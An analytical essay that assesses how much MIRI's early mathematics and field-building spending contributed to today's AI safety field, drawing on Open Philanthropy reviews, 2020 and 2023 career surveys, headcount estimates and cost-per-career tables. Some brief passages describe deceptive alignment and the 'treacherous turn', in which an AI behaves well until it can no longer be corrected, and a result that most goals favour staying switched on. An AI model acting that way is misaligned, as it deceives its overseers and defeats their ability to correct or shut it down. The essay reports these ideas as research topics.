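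These papers use the 2015 mathematics, or at least its requirements, as the standard for a solution. Some also test the older concepts. *Core Safety Values* says it qualifies the orthogonality thesis, because requiring a system to be corrigible leaves only some utility functions possible. The qualification is modest, since Bostrom's claim also covered systems built without that requirement. Instrumental convergence has more mathematical support. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on.

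I know of no comparable recent use of logical induction or the work on successors in tests of language models.

Both describe agents that reason with explicit proofs or probabilities, whereas a language model's reasoning is spread across billions of numbers it learned in training.

### Open Philanthropy's assessments

Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough outside assessment of MIRI's mathematics in 2016. It reviewed five papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including an early form of logical induction, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part, and Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying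 to understand MIRI's research programme and its relevance to safety.

MIRI spent $1.65m in 2015 alone. The reviewers mostly found its work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the output as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

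That comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI. It covers only five pieces of work, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, partly to avoid papers Christiano had helped write. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This may have been true, but it also meant that an outsider had almost no way to tell good work from bad.

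More seriously, the advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. Deep learning has since driven most of the progress in AI. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when general AI would arrive, and the median answer was in nine years. If they are right, AI is developing in the way the advisers thought would make the research least useful.

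The assessors had ties to the early community. Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had both worked at FHI, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. Such ties would normally make people more generous, which makes their criticism more convincing. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had thought about the subject longest and understood it better.

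Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a two-year grant of $1.5m a year. Many of its reasons had little to do with the papers. It hoped the grant would bring more technical people into the field, valued MIRI's unusual pessimism as a check on other approaches, and noted that MIRI had "inspired, assisted, and/or incubated" other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work.

Open Philanthropy viewed MIRI's research more favourably the next year. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. Most of its advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and it gave $3.75m over three years. One expert's enthusiasm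 can justify a gamble on unusual research, but the grant is not evidence that the research turned out to be valuable.

### MIRI's own verdict and its turn to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a new, mostly private research programme to find foundations for safe AI that did not depend on the usual methods of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Later donors paid for this work, so its failure doesn't count against the early spending, although people the early community had brought in led it.

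MIRI has judged its earlier mathematics more favourably, at least informally. The employee who discussed the fundraiser online called that research "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought the later push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These were one person's opinions, given in reply to a sceptical reader who asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee gave no measure of success that an outsider could check.

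MIRI's leaders were much less positive about the field as a whole. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says that researchers, including those at MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. In 2023 the institute began to prioritize policy and public communication because it had lost hope that anybody would solve the technical problem in time, and because ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to listen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

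In a note to the strategy update, one MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still the institute's main advantage over the longer term. This person wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, who might find them more useful than philosophical arguments meant for the general public.

By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and did a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8m in 2026, including $3.2m on outreach and $2.3m on research, which covers most of its governance work. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had become a bestseller. Its central argument relies on the concepts from before 2013, and readers can follow it without knowing Löb's theorem.

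MIRI's two accounts of its past don't quite match. The 2025 appeal says technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. The strategy update says that MIRI was mainly trying to build communities and fields of inquiry from about 2006 to 2012, and that its main mathematical programme started in 2013. The second account fits the budgets and plans from those years much better. MIRI's best-known mathematics was therefore the main purpose of its spending only in the last three years of the early period.

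### The case that the research mattered more

*Corrigibility* replaced a general worry about disobedient machines with five requirements and showed exactly how a promising proposal failed. It did not solve the problem, but ten years later theorists could still use those requirements to test their own proposals. Ord guessed that specific early research was worth less than a tenth of later research. That may be about right for the theorems, but it seems too low for a clear statement of a problem that people are still trying to solve.

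The mathematics may also become useful later. Open Philanthropy's advisers were most pessimistic about its value if powerful AI arrived soon through deep learning, so it would be more likely to help if powerful AI took much longer or came from a different technology. MIRI hopes that policy will give researchers more time. Some MIRI staff have kept building on the earlier results. In 2020 Abram Demski described one of his essays as an explanation of logical induction that pointed to an important change of perspective. But after ten years, the mathematics still has no practical use.

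Early research may also have attracted some of the people whose careers count as the return on recruitment. Two researchers' accounts support this only in part. Christiano credits Yudkowsky's essays with a useful habit of thought and doesn't mention any theorems. But he wrote papers with MIRI's researchers, so the mathematics gave him a reason to work with them, even if it wasn't what first interested him.

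Hobbhahn started with *Superintelligence*, a book of arguments. He later founded Apollo Research because of deceptive alignment, a problem that resembles what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until its makers can no longer correct it. Researchers supported by MIRI developed the idea of deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper, after the early period. Research therefore contributed to Hobbhahn's career through its concepts rather than through MIRI's proofs.

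Neither man was a typical recruit. The mathematicians who attended MIRI's workshops between 2012 and 2015 are the people most likely to have been drawn by the theorems. Logicians would have had little reason to spend a week in Berkeley if MIRI had offered only a warning. MIRI could invite them to work on open problems because its researchers had already stated those problems precisely.

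## Would today's field exist without the early spending?

Some kind of field would probably exist, but it would have started later and might be working on different problems. The best evidence of how people joined the field comes from two surveys that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020 and 2023. It ran them to learn which of its own grants had worked, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of money spent before 2016.

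### The 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people what had helped them to do valuable work for the long-term future. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes the survey as an attempt to help Open Philanthropy make better grants by learning who these people were and what had brought them in. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity suggested whom to invite. They looked for people whose careers they expected to do an unusual amount of good, most of whom had come to their notice since 2017. Nearly 90% of the people on the list took part, although the questions probably took about three hours to answer.

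Respondents first answered an open question by listing things that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and chose the four most important. They then rated a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and discussion groups. "Slightly helped" added one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, and the equivalent ratings for harm subtracted the same amounts. Some of the results gave extra weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy considered most valuable.

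FHI and the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky did well on nearly every measure. So did 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university groups, and Peter Singer's works. LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI did well on some measures and worse on others.

MIRI is in neither group. Rose published only the highest scores, so MIRI's exact position is unknown, and some of CFAR's score came from workshops it ran with MIRI. Even so, Yudkowsky's writing seems to have influenced these people more than did the rest of MIRI, which paid his salary.

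FHI's high score partly reflects who answered the survey. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted respondents by field, and one category of general research consisted mostly of people associated with FHI or Open Philanthropy. Some respondents were therefore rating their own employer, which also raised OpenAI's score. In any case, later grants were paying for most of FHI's work by 2020.

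The survey mostly captured influences from 2015 to 2018. The median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, so about half did so during the early period. But because Open Philanthropy looked for recent arrivals, it left out many direct alumni of the early organisations, the people those organisations most clearly influenced.

### What people named in 2023

In 2023 Open Philanthropy again asked people to name their four main influences without showing them a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives the totals for 329 respondents, including these:

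| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone (including 12 for LessWrong) | 15 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |

The four items most closely connected with the early community are Lightcone (which now runs LessWrong), Yudkowsky's writing, Bostrom's writing and FHI. Together they received 73 mentions, but one person could name several of them. They therefore cover between 37 people (11% of respondents), if everyone who named Lightcone, Bostrom or FHI also named Yudkowsky, and 73 people (22%), if nobody named more than one. MIRI does not appear in the published list, where the lowest entries have five mentions each.

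Respondents gave different answers when they could choose from a list. Lightcone published some of the totals from the list, rounded to the nearest five, in a fundraising appeal called *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. With the list, the total for 80,000 Hours rose from 66 to 125, LessWrong from 12 to 40, university groups from 82 to 90, and Yudkowsky's writing from 37 to 45. A list may remind people of something they had forgotten, or it may lead them to pick organisations they like. The totals for university groups and Yudkowsky changed much less than the other two, which suggests that most people they had helped remembered it without a list.

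### How far to trust the answers

People have only a rough idea of why they chose their careers. In a closer look at 50 of the 2020 respondents, about a fifth had named one influence in the open question and then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Respondents were also not anonymous to Open Philanthropy and knew that it funded many of the programmes they were rating.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that Open Philanthropy found some of the 2023 respondents through capacity-building organisations. This probably inflated the totals for university groups and training programmes, and so made the early writers look less important. But people close to Open Philanthropy are also more likely to have read Yudkowsky than, say, a computer science professor who came to safety through work on unreliable software.

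Many respondents did not work on AI. The 2020 group included people in biosecurity, government policy and academic research on how to set priorities, and Rose could not tell what many of the younger ones would end up doing. The early community's share might be higher among AI specialists, who have more reason than biologists to read *Superintelligence*.

The 2020 survey missed anyone who gave up on the field, and Rose calls its results "primarily data about success stories". Rose also found that respondents criticised organisations and writings from LessWrong's rationalist culture more often than others. If people who stayed had complaints, some of those who left probably had worse ones. Even Lightcone's director, who has a strong interest in praising this community, thinks the harm done by the wider circle around it is probably comparable to the good.

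Credit also tends to go to the last step before a decision. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of Ord's *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* collected people's accounts of their careers, and in his, Wu gave most of the credit to the students who ran Harvard's AI safety group and kept telling him to apply for things. In a tally, an answer like his would count for university groups but not for Ord, although the students had gathered to discuss a danger that Ord, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had helped turn into a subject of study.

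The opposite error is to credit early donors with everything in the four items. Lightcone's team has run LessWrong since 2017 on later donations, and most of the site's writers have never received a salary for writing there. Some respondents may also have been thinking of essays that Yudkowsky published in 2022. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* quotes the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who would not be surprised if one of these essays was the main reason most of the next year's newcomers joined. Of the four items, only Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings date largely from the early period, and at most 49 respondents, or 15%, named them.

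### How large the field has become

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Benjamin Todd made the 2017 estimate, and Stephen McAleese made the later ones.

| Year | Technical staff | Other staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | a few dozen |
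| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 620 | 489 | about 1,100 |

McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety, and added up the estimates. His technical list for 2025 has at least one mistake, because it includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also misses people who work on safety at universities and companies but don't belong to a recognised safety group. His count of other staff includes some broad institutes where only a minority work on catastrophic risk.

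The true total is probably higher than 1,100. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. A single course provider is unlikely to have taught nine-tenths of the workforce, so either the field is much larger or BlueDot uses a broader definition of a safety job.

There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026, but two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships that year, and about 300 through other fellowships. That is twice as many people as McAleese found working in the whole field a year earlier, and many of the fellows presumably won't get a job in it.

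Organisations that descend directly from the early community employ roughly 8% of the field, on McAleese's figures. METR, ARC, Owain Evans's group and Armstrong's start-up have about 40 technical staff between them, and GovAI, CSER, AI Impacts and MIRI's policy staff add about 50 more. McAleese also counts about 135 people at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Any larger claim for the early spending has to depend on how it influenced people elsewhere in the field, through what they read and whom they met.

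### No field, a later field or a different one

The return on the $13m depends heavily on what would have happened without it. If there would be no field today, early donors could claim credit for nearly everything the field has done. If the field would have appeared some years later, they could claim credit for a few years of work. If a field of similar size would have formed on time around different ideas, with other people filling the same jobs, they could perhaps claim credit only for the change of subject.

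The complete absence of a field is the least likely of the three possibilities. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, published before MIRI existed, had a section on what might happen if AI researchers succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn the public about AI. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but the new language models changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, turned to safety at about the same time and for much the same reason.

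*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* mentions Hinton's concern as an example of the influence LessWrong could have, but offers no evidence that his concern came from LessWrong. Hinton himself attributes it to the progress of the technology, which is enough to explain it.

Younger people also became worried without help. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody should make sure it went well. Adam Kaufman, now at the research group Redwood, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it was too far off to affect him. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, both say that meeting other students at Harvard who already planned to work on safety led them to do the same. Nadeau had not known that anybody was working on the problem. Progress in AI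 can be enough to worry students, but they still need colleagues, a supervisor and eventually a salary to work on the problem.

Good's essay was in print for 35 years before MIRI opened, and no field formed around it. Either people had to organise one, or AI had to become good enough to make the danger seem real. By 2015 both had begun to happen.

Founding dates help to separate these two causes. Only 13 of the 70 entries on McAleese's technical list date from before 2020, but 23 date from 2021 and 2022, nearly as many as the 25 from 2023 and 2024. If public excitement over ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, had created the field, most of the entries from 2020 onwards should have started after that release. Policy and advocacy organisations fit that pattern better, with 6 from 2021 and 2022 and 18 from the next two years.

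Technical research was already growing quickly before the public paid much attention to AI. GPT-3's release in 2020 may have prompted some of this growth, but the founders of new organizations also needed donors who already believed AI risk was a problem and recruits who understood it. Most of these donors and recruits came from effective altruism and the networks around LessWrong. The early community probably made less difference in policy, where governments created some of the largest new bodies.

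### How much later would the field have been?

On this evidence, the field would most likely exist without the early spending but be some years behind. Russell and a few machine-learning researchers would probably have started work around 2016 anyway, as deep learning improved. But even with MIRI, FHI and funding from Open Philanthropy, the field had only a few dozen people in 2017. Without them, it might still have been that small when ChatGPT came out.

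If the field had had 50 people in 2022 instead of 400, growing at the same rate as McAleese's total, which rose 2.75 times between 2022 and 2025, would have brought it to about 140 people, an eighth of its actual size. It would probably have grown faster than that, because Hinton's warnings and the new government institutes would have attracted people even to a much smaller field. The shortage would have been worst among experienced staff, because a government can't give people five years' experience in the few months it takes to create an institute.

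Newcomers would also have had less to read. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* says that in 2017 learning the field from public material took more than 200 hours, if it was possible at all, and that most people depended on talking to a few researchers around MIRI and Christiano. By 2020, learning it took 20 to 30 hours. Later donors paid for the website that made this possible, but the early circle supplied many of the ideas and some of the people who explained them.

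For individuals, the delay might have been short. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, though he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. Both accounts, from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, concern recent programmes. A six-month delay may be typical in a field with many ways in, but in 2008 there were hardly any besides MIRI and FHI, so a person who missed them might have waited ten years for another chance.

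### Would it have had the same ideas?

If the field had begun with machine-learning professors in 2016, or with governments in 2023, it would surely have studied misuse, unreliable systems and ways of testing models. It is less clear that it would have looked for models that behave well in order to hide their goals. Researchers around MIRI and FHI worked on that problem for years before anyone could test for it.

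Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, visited the Beijing Academy of AI and found researchers there using almost the same risk categories as a LessWrong post. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* presents this as a sign of the community's influence. Clifford said he didn't know how much of the similarity was cause and effect. Chinese and Western researchers had been meeting for some time, so the categories may have spread that way, or people who think carefully about the same technology may arrive at similar lists.

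How much the ideas matter depends on what kind of safety research one thinks is useful. In a discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one commenter guessed that people from effective altruism had done about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. The commenter thought that alignment needs researchers who focus on it, and that work done for other purposes would rarely help with the hardest parts. Someone who expects ordinary engineering to solve most of the problem would put the figure far lower. Nobody can check either estimate until it is clearer which research helped.

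Even people who came to the field independently used what the early community had built. Russell spoke at FHI in 2013, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the research centre he opened at Berkeley in 2016. Bengio signed FLI's March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. When he founded his own safety organisation, LawZero, in 2025, FLI, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among its first donors. Russell and Bengio came to worry about AI on their own, but this help let them act on that worry sooner than they could have without such funders.

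Without the early spending, the field would therefore most plausibly have formed later, with partly different ideas. It might have been better in some ways, with closer ties to universities and more varied funding, but it would have had less time to work.

### What did each additional career cost?

Estimating the cost per additional career requires knowing the early spending, the number of people it influenced, and the share of them who would otherwise have done something else. The table applies the 2023 survey's percentages to the 1,100 people in McAleese's latest count.

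| | Cautious | Middle | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early spending | $20m | $13m | $8.5m |
| People in the field | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Share with an early influence in their top four | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| People influenced | 121 | 165 | 242 |
| Share who would not have joined otherwise | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Additional careers | 12 | 41 | 121 |
| Cost of each | $1.7m | $320,000 | $70,000 |

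The spending figures are the generous, central and strict totals for the early community. Counting all of this money as recruitment spending, including what paid for research, overstates what the careers alone cost. The totals exclude what later donors and employers spent on the same people.

The share of people who would not have joined the field otherwise is the least well-supported number. The 10% comes from an illustration by 80,000 Hours: if BlueDot's courses made each of 1,000 people 10% more likely to join the field, they produced the equivalent of 100 careers. The 25% and 50% are guesses. An influence that someone ranks among the top four in their life presumably mattered more than a typical online course, but most respondents had three other such influences.

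Some of these careers may also have displaced other people's. If donors can pay for only 1,100 jobs, one more applicant changes who gets a job but not how many people have one. 80,000 Hours argues that the best candidate is often much better than the next best, and that organisations sometimes fail to fill a post. If so, an additional person still adds something, though less than a whole career's work.

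If the early spending only brought people in sooner, the cost per career rises. Suppose all 165 people in the middle column would have joined anyway, but a year later. The $13m then bought 165 years of work, equal to 11 careers of 15 years each, at $1.2m per career. If the delay is Brewer's six months instead of a year, the cost doubles to $2.4m per career.

Counting only direct alumni gives a similar answer. At least a dozen people who worked for or received funding from MIRI or FHI before 2016 went on to long careers in safety research, grantmaking or running organisations. If half of them would have done so anyway, the early money added six careers, at about $2.2m each. This count leaves out people who only attended a workshop, since some of them were already established in the field. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* mentions that Ilya Sutskever went to a CFAR workshop in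 2015, but he was already a leading AI researcher, so his career can hardly be credited to the workshop.

The cost per additional person could be much lower if the early community made the whole field grow sooner. Between 2022 and 2025 the field grew by about 40% a year. If it had been one year behind, it would have had about 785 people in 2025, 315 fewer than it did. That puts the cost at roughly $41,000 per additional person. This estimate assumes that the field grew because its existing members recruited others. To the extent that news about AI drew people in, a field that started late would have caught up, and the gain would shrink toward the estimates based on individual careers.

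The range therefore runs from about $40,000 to $2.4m. The lowest figure credits the early community with growth that ChatGPT and later donors helped to cause, and the highest assumes that none of the community's readers changed careers because of what they read. A figure between $300,000 and $1.2m is easier to defend. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 a year for a company researcher, that would pay for one to four years of one person's work.

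Later recruiters provide a comparison. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* divides the number of times people picked each influence from the 2023 list by what it had spent since 2020, and Lightcone comes out ahead of 80,000 Hours, university groups and conferences. Its director calls the calculation an abuse of numbers. Using the same budgets with the answers people gave before they saw the list changes the order:

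| Influence | Approximate spending | Mentions without a list | Mentions per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | $18m | 82 | 4.6 |
| Early community (Yudkowsky, Bostrom, FHI) | $13m | 58 | 4.5 |
| 80,000 Hours | $19.5m | 66 | 3.4 |
| Conferences | $19.5m | 38 | 1.9 |
| Lightcone | $8m | 15 | 1.9 |

Lightcone drops from first place to joint last, so small differences in this table mean little. The early community does about as well as the best of the later recruiters, even though hardly any jobs existed when it spent its money. But it had an advantage, because its books and essays had circulated for five to fifteen years by the time of the survey, while the other budgets cover only about three years of work whose effects had barely begun.
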